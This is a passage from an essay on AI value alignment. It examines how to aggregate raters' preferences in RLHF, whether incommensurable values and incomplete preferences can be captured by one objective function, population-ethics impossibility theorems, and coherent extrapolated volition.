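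Because the possible impacts form a convex set, a developer can use standard methods to find the impact with the highest total welfare, subject to conditions such as a limit on how much any person or group may lose. This produces one objective and one policy, with the weights and limits stated in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single model without a common objective can have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as following the preferences of a randomly chosen person. They illustrate the different rules with real preferences about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, replies from language models and trolley problems.

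Stating the weights does not justify them. The method infers how strong people's preferences are from how consistently they choose, and it assumes that everyone's choices are equally random. Someone who answers carefully will therefore seem to have stronger preferences than someone tired or distracted, and will have more influence on the sum even when everyone is weighted equally.

### Asking each rater more than once

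All of these methods would benefit from better data, which may take little extra work to collect. In the population where a fifth of the raters choose y 90 percent of the time and the rest choose it 40 percent of the time, suppose the developer asks each rater twice and the answers are independent. Then 58 percent of raters give the same answer both times, compared with 50 percent if everyone were indifferent. The developer can tell from this that the raters differ, but can't yet tell which reply has the higher average utility, because a population with y and z swapped would give the same figures.

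Asking about different pairs of replies can fill that gap. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies in which preferences are linear in known features. In both, one comparison per rater is not enough to tell whether a reply has broad appeal or divides people, so a developer who cares about equality can't act on that concern. Under some mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how types of preference are distributed in the population. Other researchers get nearly complete information by asking raters for the best of three replies, or use the time raters take to answer as a sign of how strongly they feel.

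A developer with extra comparisons can still train one reward model and one policy, and can now choose whether the reward model represents the sum of people's utilities, their product or the position of the worst-off. The standard method doesn't allow this choice because the information it requires is lost before training begins. But the developer has to be able to link each rater's responses, and the results still depend on the assumption that a single scale can represent each person's preferences.

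## Values that share no common scale

Suppose Nora, a student with two good offers, asks an AI careers adviser whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Only her own life is at stake, so the adviser doesn't have to weigh her preferences or welfare against anyone else's. But if it works by maximizing an objective function, it still has to assign each career a single number. Nora may care about both income and artistic fulfillment but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other, in which case asking her more questions won't produce those numbers.

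### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Values that share no common scale are incommensurable. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, though philosophers use both words differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for such options, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, calls options incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them.

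Options can sometimes be compared even when the values behind them are incommensurable. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* quotes Chang's example of justice and mercy. The two may have no common unit, but a policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. The comparison works because it specifies a respect in which to compare them, here legitimacy, which Chang calls a covering consideration. Nora could likewise say at once that a good career in law is better for her than a miserable one in music, although she has no exchange rate between income and art.

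The post concludes that RLHF developers should ask raters which reply is better for humanity, instead of scoring helpfulness and harmfulness separately and then combining the scores, which requires an exchange rate between the two values. This could help when raters have a clear overall judgment. But the reward model would still give every reply a score, including replies that no rater could rank, so it matters whether some options really are incomparable.

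### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some values share no common scale, using a choice between careers as an example. His argument, which Chang later named the small-improvement argument, has four steps.

1. Nora judges that neither law nor music would be a better career for her.
2. A slightly better version of the legal career, "law+", has the same work and colleagues but a slightly higher salary. It is better than law.
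3. Law+ is still not better than music. A small raise doesn't settle the matter.
4. If law and music were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than music. Law+ is better than law but not better than music, so law and music are not equally good.

The two careers are incomparable, since neither is better and they are not equally good. The test in the third step distinguishes this from a tie. If Nora were choosing between two identical ten-dollar bills, adding a cent to one would settle her choice.

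No assignment of single numbers can match these judgments. Law+ must score higher than law, and music must score at least as high as law+ because law+ is not better than music. Music would then score higher than law, which contradicts the judgment that music is not better than law. Using ordinal numbers doesn't help, since the contradiction depends only on their order. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* makes the general point that no numbers can give the positions of incomparable options in an order of value.

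The argument therefore counts against a single objective even for one person, before any aggregation begins. Nora's judgments violate completeness, which Harsanyi's original theorem assumes for everyone. How serious this problem is depends on why the small raise leaves Nora undecided.

### Uncertainty, vagueness, parity or no relation

Nora may simply not know which career is better. On this view, one of them is better or they are exactly equal, and the raise leaves her undecided because it is small compared with her uncertainty. She could learn more about both careers, and the kind of machine Russell proposes could keep learning what she wants.

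Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's reply to this view. Suppose someone has tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and compares them only by how good they taste to that person. Neither may taste better, and whipped cream may improve the pie without making it better than the sorbet. The example shows that ignorance about the future can't explain every case. But people can also be unsure how much they enjoy something, so the example doesn't rule out uncertainty altogether.

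John Broome explains hard choices by vagueness instead. In his chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022, edited by Andersson and Herlitz), he compares "better" with "redder". Some purples are clearly redder than a given reddish orange, some clearly are not, and for those in between there is no definite answer. A vague word has many precise versions, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of them. Law might be better than music under some sharpenings of "better" and worse under others. Law+ is better than law under all of them, but its small raise changes how law compares with music under only a few.

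Broome once had a stronger argument for this view, based on what he called the collapsing principle. If option A is definitely not better than option B, but it is not definite that B is no better than A, then B is definitely better than A. Luke Elson persuaded him that the principle doesn't always hold. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and cares about no other difference in size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, so the principle makes France definitely better than Ireland, which is possible only if France is definitely large. But applying the principle to France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

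Broome now relies more on how gradually comparisons change. As the musical career improves, with a finer orchestra or a safer contract, the case for choosing it over law seems to get steadily stronger. Vagueness can explain this because music is better than law under more and more sharpenings. If some range of musical careers were definitely not better than law, worse than it, or equal to it, all of them would have the same standing relative to law. Broome grants that this evidence is not conclusive either.

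Chang thinks two options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference of one kind can't make comparable people incomparable, so we can work back along the series and conclude that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. But many small steps can also seem to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, and Elson has asked whether Chang's argument makes the same mistake.

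Raz concludes more simply that the two careers cannot be compared in value. Nora has good reasons for each, and she can rationally choose either.

| Explanation | How law and music compare | What a single score can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | One is better or they are equal, but Nora doesn't know which | The true ranking, if anyone can discover it |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | One sharpening, but not the indeterminacy |
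| Parity | They stand in a fourth relation | Only better, worse and equal |
| No relation | Neither is better and they are not equal | Only better, worse and equal |

A designer can still assign numbers to the careers under any of these explanations. Scores of 1 for law, 2 for law+ and 3 for music are consistent with Nora's only definite preference, law+ over law. But they also imply that music is better than both legal careers, which she doesn't believe. So if the small-improvement argument is sound, no objective function can represent Nora's values exactly, though an adviser using one need not contradict any preference she has.

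### Pluralism across people

In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin suggested that conflicts between different kinds of liberty may be conflicts between absolute and incommensurable values. If such conflicts allow several reasonable choices, two people can rank a freer society and a more equal one differently without either being mistaken. A reward model that treats their disagreement as noise around a single correct ranking would then be estimating something that doesn't exist.

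Pluralism alone doesn't show that values lack a common scale, because options that serve different values can be comparable. But if values do lack a common scale, a better voting rule can't solve the problem. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines experts who agree, with complete certainty, on all the values an AI should respect. They also agree that no exact set of weights for those values is correct. There is no disagreement to aggregate and no uncertainty to reduce, but the designer still has no correct objective function. Wang thinks replacing preferences with norms for each social role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, leaves the same difficulty because those norms can conflict too.

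### Experiments on incomplete preferences

A choice doesn't show whether the person who made it had a preference. If Nora has to pick a career and chooses law, an observer can't tell whether she preferred it. Experimenters therefore have to give people another way to reveal gaps in their preferences. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), for instance, subjects could choose several items at once, which helps to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences.

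In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked people to rank gambles for money whose probabilities were a matter of judgment, and paid them based on preferences estimated from their rankings. About 40 percent of subjects said they could not rank some of the gambles, though they said this infrequently. These gaps in their preferences were about as common among people with precise beliefs about the probabilities as among people with imprecise ones, and about as common when the probabilities were known. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps came more from tastes than from beliefs. When they forced subjects to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals. If such indirect signs are counted, up to 98 percent of subjects may have had incomplete preferences.

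Gaps in a person's preferences can come from beliefs as well as tastes. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates the two sources in a formal model. Someone with indecisive beliefs considers several sets of probabilities, while someone with indecisive tastes considers several utility functions.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) studied indecisive beliefs using choices between risky prospects, whose probabilities are known, and ambiguous prospects, whose probabilities are unknown. In their first experiment, about half the participants made choices that didn't fit models combining complete preferences with certainty independence. Certainty independence means that a preference between two prospects doesn't change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a sure amount. A second experiment tested whether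 these participants had incomplete preferences or complete preferences that violated certainty independence. About half of them, or about a quarter of the original participants, behaved as if their preferences were incomplete. Another third of them seemed to like randomizing between the two kinds of prospect, and the behavior of the rest fitted both explanations. Further experiments ruled out choice mistakes, regret aversion and several other causes.

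Both studies are evidence against completeness as a description of real people's preferences. Neither shows that values are incommensurable, since every prize was money. Because subjects in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment reported gaps in their preferences infrequently, a single utility function might still describe most of their choices well. The effect of forced choice is more worrying for RLHF, because if people's rankings become less consistent when they have to choose, some of the disagreement in the data may come from requiring a choice.

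### The money pump

Defenders of completeness reply that a person with gaps in her preferences can end up worse off through trades that each seem permissible. Suppose Nora holds an offer of law+. She trades it for music, and later trades music for law. Both trades seem permissible because in each case neither option is better than the other, but she now has law, which is worse than the law+ she could have kept. If she then pays a fee to get law+ back, she is where she started but poorer, and someone could repeat this cycle, known to philosophers as a money pump.

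The argument has more force against people whose preferences form a cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to make every trade. Nora has no such reason to make either of hers, so at worst her preferences fail to prevent the loss. But a machine that chose at random among incomparable options would sometimes make both trades, and over thousands of decisions the losses could add up.

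Nora can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After she gives up law+ for music, she can keep music or return to law+, but she can't accept law. If her definite preferences are transitive, this rule always leaves her something to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley, Adam Bales and Steve Petersen to argue that rational agents need not have the complete, globally coherent preferences that expected utility theory requires.

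The rule makes Nora's past matter in a way that may look arbitrary. Someone with identical preferences who was never offered law+ could trade music for law, while Nora can't. Broome discusses the similar case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France who had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Broome says that once the student has chosen to stay, it would be irrational to drop that intention without thinking. But he may reconsider it, and he could then leave on worse terms than those he first refused. Chang thinks that people can commit themselves to one of two options that are on a par and so create new reasons for it. If Nora committed herself to music, she would have more reason to stay with it. Broome answers that people can also drift into a decision without committing themselves.

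Broome argues that vagueness explains the case better. However "better" is made precise, either law+ is better than music or music is better than law. Nora therefore definitely makes a mistake if she trades law+ for music and then music for law, although there may be no answer to which trade was the mistake. This explains what is wrong with making both trades, but not what she should do after the first.

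An AI system can follow the rule even if rationality doesn't require it. A designer who wants to prevent the loss can program the rule in, as long as the system keeps a record of the options it has turned down. A critic could correctly point out that after the first trade, the system behaves as if it had an objective function that ranks music at least as high as law+ and law+ above law. But if Nora had kept law+ instead, the system would have behaved as if law+ ranked at least as high as music. Her preferences didn't fix either function in advance, so the money pump gives a designer a reason to build in memory, but not to start with a complete objective.

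### Whether a choice sets a price

Even a system with incomplete preferences has to act, and some defenders of a single objective argue that any action implies relative weights for the values at stake. Wang describes software for self-driving cars that scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably. The weights also affect how the car distributes risk among people on the road, though nobody claims that they are an ethical judgment about it.

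Another of Wang's cases is the allocation of livers for transplant. Sending livers farther gives sicker patients more equal access wherever they live, but it increases transport time and the risk of damage. The operations researcher Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used historical American data to simulate hundreds of possible policies. One policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers ruled out policies that were worse than some alternative in every respect and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The policy they adopt determines how much geographic equality counts against other goals, and therefore which patients get livers, even if they never put a number on that tradeoff.

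This reply is right that designers are responsible for the tradeoffs their systems make, but a single choice doesn't reveal how much the chooser values each thing. In Wang's example, someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a vacation may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference only while thinking about the choice. The choice alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Even if the person did prefer Lisbon, the choice shows only that Lisbon's advantages were enough and doesn't set an exact exchange rate. Working out a rate takes many consistent choices, and people forced to choose in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment were less consistent.

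Raz argued that some values would change if people put a price on them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any sum, since he thinks a person who takes the money need not be acting against reason. On this view, an AI assistant that put a price on a marriage would misunderstand it, even if its advice were good. Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in.

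In practice, people can also make tradeoffs without a complete set of exchange rates between values. Policymakers can allocate livers by one rule and kidneys by another, and revise either when they dislike the results. An objective function that covers all such decisions fixes an exact rate for each, including cases nobody has considered. If it ranks a career in law and a career in music as equal, it will recommend law once the law salary rises by a dollar a year.

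### Objectives that allow gaps

Several kinds of objective can leave options unranked. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities made up of several numbers, utilities given as intervals, partial orders and CP-nets. A partial order is a ranking that may have gaps. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, records preferences that depend on circumstances, such as "if the child is in danger, tell the parents, other things being equal". It leaves two options unranked when these preferences don't settle which is better.

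Intervals are the simplest of these, since one option is better than another if its whole interval lies above the other's. But they can't represent Nora's case if she stays undecided after a small improvement to either music or law. Let music+ be a slightly better version of music.

- The bottom of law+'s interval must lie above the top of law's, because law+ is better than law. It can't lie above the top of music's, because law+ is not better than music. The top of music's interval is therefore higher than the top of law's.
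- The same reasoning about music+ makes the top of law's interval higher than the top of music's, which is a contradiction.

Using several numbers avoids this problem. Suppose the adviser scores each career separately for pay and fulfillment, and ranks one career above another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one. Law+ then ranks above law, and neither is comparable with music.

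Pareto optimization leaves too many options unranked. Wang points out that it can't rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect. It also can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, since both may involve trading some of one value for more of another.

A set of utility functions comes closer to what people like Nora seem to think. One option is better than another if every function in the set ranks it higher. Nora thinks pay should count for between 40 and 60 percent of the total, and no exact figure is correct.

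| Career | Pay | Fulfillment | Total if pay counts 40% | Total if pay counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law+ | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Sales | 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Law+ is better than law at every weight in the range. Music is better than both at 40 percent and worse than both at 60, so the raise doesn't settle the choice between music and law. Music is better than sales at every weight in the range, but Pareto optimization would not have ranked it above sales, because sales pays more.

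Sets of functions can also rank some gambles whose outcomes are incomparable. In an example based on one by the philosopher Caspar Hare, Nora can have one of two tickets, and a coin toss decides her career. The first ticket gives her law+ on heads and music+ on tails. The second gives her music on heads and law on tails. The two tickets lead to incomparable careers whichever way the coin lands, so comparing them one result at a time gives no reason to prefer either. But every function in the set gives the first ticket a higher average, because it offers an improved version of each career with the same probability as the second ticket does. Hare also thinks she should take the first ticket.

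Wang suggests building AI agents on this principle, with several reward models that weight an agent's objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If their rankings differ, the agent recognizes the choice as hard, and a small improvement to one option won't necessarily make the rankings match. Wang hasn't tested this concept. It would probably be slower and more expensive than a single model, and someone still has to decide which weights to allow. The range of weights also has exact limits, so that 40 percent is included and 39 percent is not, although Nora would hardly draw such a line.

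Wang also claims that no current AI agent can identify incomparable options, because they all work by optimizing. But the agent Wang proposes detects hard choices from disagreement among its reward models, each of which is an ordinary optimizer. This suggests that the limit applies to systems with a single function, not to machines in general.

Once an agent recognizes a hard choice, Wang considers having it hand the decision to a human, pick at random, or change its own objectives until it has a preference. A human can't take over every hard choice a car makes in traffic, and an agent that rewrites its objectives might adopt ones that people don't want. Goodman thinks that only people can resolve such choices, because only they can commit themselves to one of the options. In *Apples and oranges*, Allan McCay (2025) suggests that difficulty with incommensurable values could slow the automation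 of legal work and leave advanced AI short of true superintelligence. That would follow only if people could resolve these conflicts in a way that machines couldn't, because no amount of intelligence will reveal whether law or music is better if the two really are incomparable.

### Adding up incomplete preferences

In 2015, Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon published a version of Harsanyi's theorem for people whose preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. It represents each person's preferences with a set of utility functions, and society's with another set. Suppose society ranks x at least as high as y whenever everyone does. Then each of society's functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no negative weights. Society may need several such sums, and it ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first scores at least as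 high on every sum.

In the AI tutor example, the boy's utilities are still 1 for silence, 0.8 for urging him to talk to an adult, and 0 for telling his parents. His father's are still 0 for silence and 1 for telling. But suppose the father can't give an exact value for urging, and any number from 0.1 to 0.5 fits his preferences. With equal weights on these scales, silence and telling each total 1, while urging totals anything from 0.9 to 1.3, so the tutor can't conclude that urging is better. If the father's range were 0.25 to 0.5, urging would total at least 1.05 and be the best option for every value in that range, even though he still couldn't give an exact one.

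A designer who insists on a single objective can pick one function from each person's set and add them up. The sum never contradicts a preference that everyone definitely shares. In the first case, though, the tutor urges the boy to talk to an adult if the designer uses 0.3 for the father, but not if the designer uses 0.1. Both numbers fit the father's preferences equally well, so the designer's choice between them determines what the tutor does.

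## Impossibility results when the population can change

The theorems of Arrow and Harsanyi both assume a fixed group of people, like the boy, his father and the 23 raters, who exist whichever option wins. An AI system that made large decisions over many generations could not assume this. Suppose a government asks such a system to plan energy, housing and parental leave for the next two centuries. These policies affect when people meet and whether they can afford children, and a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. Two different plans would therefore lead to different people being born, and probably to different numbers of people.

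Unanimity gives little guidance in such a choice, because most of the people it affects will exist under only one of the plans. A welfare function also needs a rule about population size, because the sum and the average of people's welfare can now rank the options differently. For example, 2,000 people with a welfare of 75 have a higher total but a lower average than 1,000 people at 90. Asking raters is unlikely to settle the matter. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding (2018) describes near-total disagreement about the ideal size of the future population. Anti-natalists such as the philosopher David Benatar, for example, object to creating any new people.

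### The mere addition argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that a few harmless-looking judgments about population size imply a conclusion most people don't want to accept. His argument requires a scale on which 0 represents a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare level of 90. Adding another 1,000 people at 50, whose lives are well worth living, doesn't seem to make things worse if the first group is unaffected. Moving everyone to 75 then looks like an improvement, because it raises the total from 140,000 to 150,000 and the average from 70 to 75, and removes the inequality. It follows that 2,000 people at 75 are better than 1,000 people at 90, provided that "not worse" means "at least as good", as it does if completeness holds.

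We can repeat the two steps. In the table, each round doubles the population by adding people at five ninths of the existing welfare level, then brings everyone to five sixths of that level.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 75 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 36.2 | 1.16 million |
| 10 | 1.02 million | 14.5 | 14.9 million |
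| 25 | 33.6 billion | 0.94 | 31.7 billion |

After 25 rounds, the argument implies that a population of 33.6 billion people whose lives are barely worth living is better than one of 1,000 people with excellent lives. Parfit imagined such barely worthwhile lives as little more than potatoes and Muzak. He used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the general claim that, for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

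### One of Arrhenius's theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems of this kind, several from conditions weaker than Parfit's. Thomas gives short proofs of them in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. The second theorem shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy these four conditions if "better than" is transitive.

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations have the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.
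- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living produces a population at least as good as the original.
- Inequality aversion: take any group of well-off people and any lower level of welfare. If enough people live at that lower level, bringing everybody to a given level in between is at least as good as leaving things alone.
- Quality: at least one population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living.

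Four futures show the conflict. Suppose the quality condition protects a population of 1,000 people at welfare level 100, and a million people are enough for inequality aversion to apply.

| Future | Population |
|---|---|
| W | 1,000 people at 100 |
| X | 1,000 people at 101 and a million at 1 |
| Y | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| Z | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

Dominance addition makes X at least as good as W. Inequality aversion makes Y at least as good as X, since a million people gain when the best-off thousand fall to 2. Z is better than Y by egalitarian dominance. But the quality condition makes W at least as good as Z, so the ranking is circular.

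A critic would probably attack the inequality aversion condition, because the thousand people lose almost everything. Thomas points out that the condition is plausible partly because of the assumption that welfare comes in small steps, each worth about as much as a gram of chocolate. If a finite number of such steps leads from 101 down to 1, it is hard to see at what point a loss could become so serious that no number of gains at lower levels of welfare would make up for it. Some philosophers accept that there is such a point, and hold that excellent lives have a kind of value that no number of mediocre lives can match. They can escape the circle, but they must say that one small step matters more than any number of others.

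### Eckersley's case against utility functions

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Such theorems appear to show that no formula for how good an outcome is for a population can respect all of our strong ethical intuitions. If so, a system that maximizes a formula will act against one of those intuitions whenever the right circumstances arise, however carefully its designers chose the formula. Learning the formula from people would not help if they hold all four of the judgments above, because no consistent function matches those judgments. Eckersley's examples include medical decision support and autonomous weapons, and he extends the warning to bureaucracies that follow rigid rules.

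He proposes replacing a definite objective with an uncertain one, and considers two ways of representing it. The system could have a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or it could assign probabilities to several complete rankings. In both settings he turns the impossibility theorems into what he calls uncertainty theorems, which set a minimum level of uncertainty for the system.

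With a partial order, the system must be uncertain about at least two of the conditions to avoid contradicting any of them. Suppose it accepted the first three comparisons among the futures and left only W and Z unranked. Since X is at least as good as W, Y is at least as good as X, and Z is better than Y, transitivity would rank Z above W, contradicting the condition on that pair. Leaving any other single pair unranked fails in the same way, because the other three comparisons together imply a ranking that contradicts the condition on that pair.

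Every complete ranking of the four futures gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong. If a system assigns probabilities to the rankings, the probabilities of violating each comparison must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 25 percent or more. The system could put all its doubt on one condition or spread it across the four. For a circle of n comparisons, at least one of the probabilities must be 1/n or more.

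These proofs are sound, but they give little guidance on how the system should act. Suppose it spreads its doubt evenly, so that it considers each comparison 75 percent likely to be right. If it always moves to the future that is more likely to be better, it goes from W to X to Y to Z and back to W. This is Condorcet's majority cycle again, with rankings in place of voters. If the system instead gives each ranking numerical scores and maximizes their average, it has a single objective function, which is certain to violate at least one condition. The proposal makes a practical difference only if doubt changes what the system does, for example by making it stop and consult people. Eckersley ends with two conjectures about how uncertainty in an AI's objectives relates to severe unintended consequences, and the case for his proposal would have to rest on that relationship.

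### Giving up one condition

A utilitarian can answer that the theorem still allows a consistent function, provided it violates at least one of the four conditions, and that different formulas violate different ones.

| Formula | W | X | Y | Z | Condition it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100,000 | 1,101,000 | 2,002,000 | 3,003,000 | Quality |
| Average welfare | 100 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 | Dominance addition |
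| Sum weighted by rank | 10,000 | 10,100 | 200 | 300 | Inequality aversion |

The last formula lists people from best off to worst off and gives each person's welfare one percent less weight than the previous person's. It is a version of a principle that the philosopher Theodore Sider constructed but declined to endorse because of its implications for distribution.

Average utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can rank adding one person in torment above adding many happy people. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100. Adding 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person in torment, at −100, lowers it only to 99.8. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the sadistic conclusion. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's compromise between total and average welfare also implies it, as does critical-level utilitarianism,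 which counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold.

Arrhenius then proves that dropping dominance addition is not enough. No complete ranking based only on welfare avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, never prefers an unequal population to an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare, and also meets three modest conditions:

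- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If adding some people who are worse off than everyone else makes things worse, then adding a greater number who are worse off still is at least as bad.
- For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person whose life is slightly bad is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.

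This proof assumes completeness, so a designer might try to avoid the result by leaving some populations unranked. Arrhenius doubts that anyone who cares only about welfare, and thinks it can be compared between people, has a good reason to leave such gaps. Thomas's proofs don't assume completeness, so gaps help only if the designer also drops some of the conditions.

Total utilitarians accept the repugnant conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, claims that four arguments support it, while the case against it relies only on an intuition that several influences may distort. For example, people have no intuitive grasp of the difference between a billion and a trillion lives, and they may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one. On this view, the circle from W to Z is an argument for preferring Z.

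Anyone who accepts that argument must also consider another of Arrhenius's theorems, which leads from similar conditions to the very repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population also contains people with terrible lives. For example, a total utilitarian must prefer 1,000 people at −100 together with 300,000 people at 1 to 1,000 people at 100, because the first population's total is 200,000 and the second's is 100,000. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) therefore replaces the quality condition with one only slightly stronger than avoiding this result. Thomas found a mistake in the proof, and the corrected version yields a somewhat weaker conclusion that he considers not much less repugnant. Total utilitarianism remains consistent, but a government might hesitate to give a machine an objective that has these implications and can't be overruled.

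### Whether the repugnant conclusion matters

Some people who are not total utilitarians also reject the quality condition as a requirement. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) state that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. The 29 signatories do not endorse the conclusion as a group, and they disagree about why it should not be decisive. Some think it is true, and others think the idea of a life barely worth living is too unclear to build a test on. The signatories also cite Parfit, who wrote late in his career that people cannot reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

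One argument is that theories that seem to avoid the repugnant conclusion imply something like it in other cases. Suppose 100 million people have already lived, with an average welfare of 0. Adding 1,000 people at 100 raises the average to 0.001, while adding a million people at 3 raises it to about 0.03. Average utilitarianism then favors the million mediocre lives over the thousand excellent ones, just as total utilitarianism does.

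In the online discussion of Spears (2021), *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics*, critics objected that the joint article was mostly a statement of opinion backed by distinguished names. Dean Spears, one of the signatories, answered that it takes a substantive position. The critics are right that signatures don't refute an intuition. But the article weakens Eckersley's argument, which assumes that a machine must respect every condition in the theorems. If experts who have studied the quality condition for decades don't consider it binding, a machine designed without it is not obviously defective.

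### Decisions without a ranking

Someone who finds all four conditions compelling might try to avoid the problem by building a system that follows rules about right and wrong actions instead of ranking outcomes. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022), also by Arrhenius, shows that the problem remains. Suppose a system can bring about W, X, Y or Z, and it follows rules modeled on the earlier conditions.

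1. Choosing Y is wrong, because the system could make the same number of people equally well off at a higher level by choosing Z.
2. If choosing Y is wrong, so is choosing X, which has the same number of people, more inequality and a lower average.
3. If choosing X is wrong, so is choosing W, because X improves the lives of the thousand people and adds only lives worth living.
4. If choosing W is wrong, so is choosing Z, because everyone in W has an excellent life and everyone in Z has one barely worth living.

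All four choices are wrong, so the system cannot act without breaking a rule. The argument doesn't rank outcomes or rely on transitivity. It assumes only that every situation offers at least one action that is not wrong. Inconsistent intuitions are therefore a problem for every method of making decisions, including the partial orders that Eckersley recommends, and not just for objective functions. Eckersley's proposal still has the advantage of showing where the conflict lies, whereas a function resolves the conflict in advance without showing that it existed. But a designer could also keep the function and instruct the system to consult people before any decision that would change the size of a population.

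### How often the problem arises

Most AI systems in use never choose between populations. An AI tutor that decides whether to tell a boy's parents about bullying doesn't need an objective that ranks a thousand excellent lives against a million poor ones. Eckersley calls this kind of response to the impossibility results "small-scale evasion". Zuber and colleagues argue similarly that the repugnant conclusion assumes populations can grow without limit, and that theories that disagree about it may imply the same public policy in every feasible case.

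That seems a good reason not to worry about chatbots, but it is weaker for the machines that prompted the argument. A system that maximizes a score searches for the highest-scoring option, and if it could create vast populations, options like Z could become real. The disagreement also arises in less extreme cases. The system that plans parental leave may have to choose between 1,000 people at a welfare level of 90 and 2,000 at 75, where total utilitarianism favors the larger population and average utilitarianism favors the smaller one.

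## Whether disagreement about values would end with better information

Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems take people's preferences as given. A defender of a single objective can reply that an AI should serve the preferences people would have with better information. The boy may want silence because he expects revenge from his classmates, and his father may want to know at once because he imagines something worse than what is happening. If both knew how each option would turn out, both might want the tutor to urge the boy to speak up, and the tutor would have no conflict to resolve.

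Arrow's theorem would still apply to better-informed rankings. But better information might remove the disagreements that produce cycles, and sometimes a small change is enough. The 23 raters' majorities form a cycle. If one of the four raters who rank the replies A, B, C switched to B, A, C, then B would beat A by 12 to 11 and C by 13 to 10. The cycle would disappear, although eleven raters would still prefer A to B. Better information could also create a cycle, and a designer who can't predict what people would conclude needs a rule for every case. Whether better information would solve the problem therefore depends on how similar people's better-informed preferences would be.

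### How the extrapolation is meant to work

Coherent extrapolated volition is the most detailed version of this reply. The AI would model each person's mind and estimate how that person's wishes would change under four conditions.

- They knew more. Fred, for example, would ask for the box with the diamond.
- They thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week of thought.
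- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
- They had "grown up farther together". The model includes how people would influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone.

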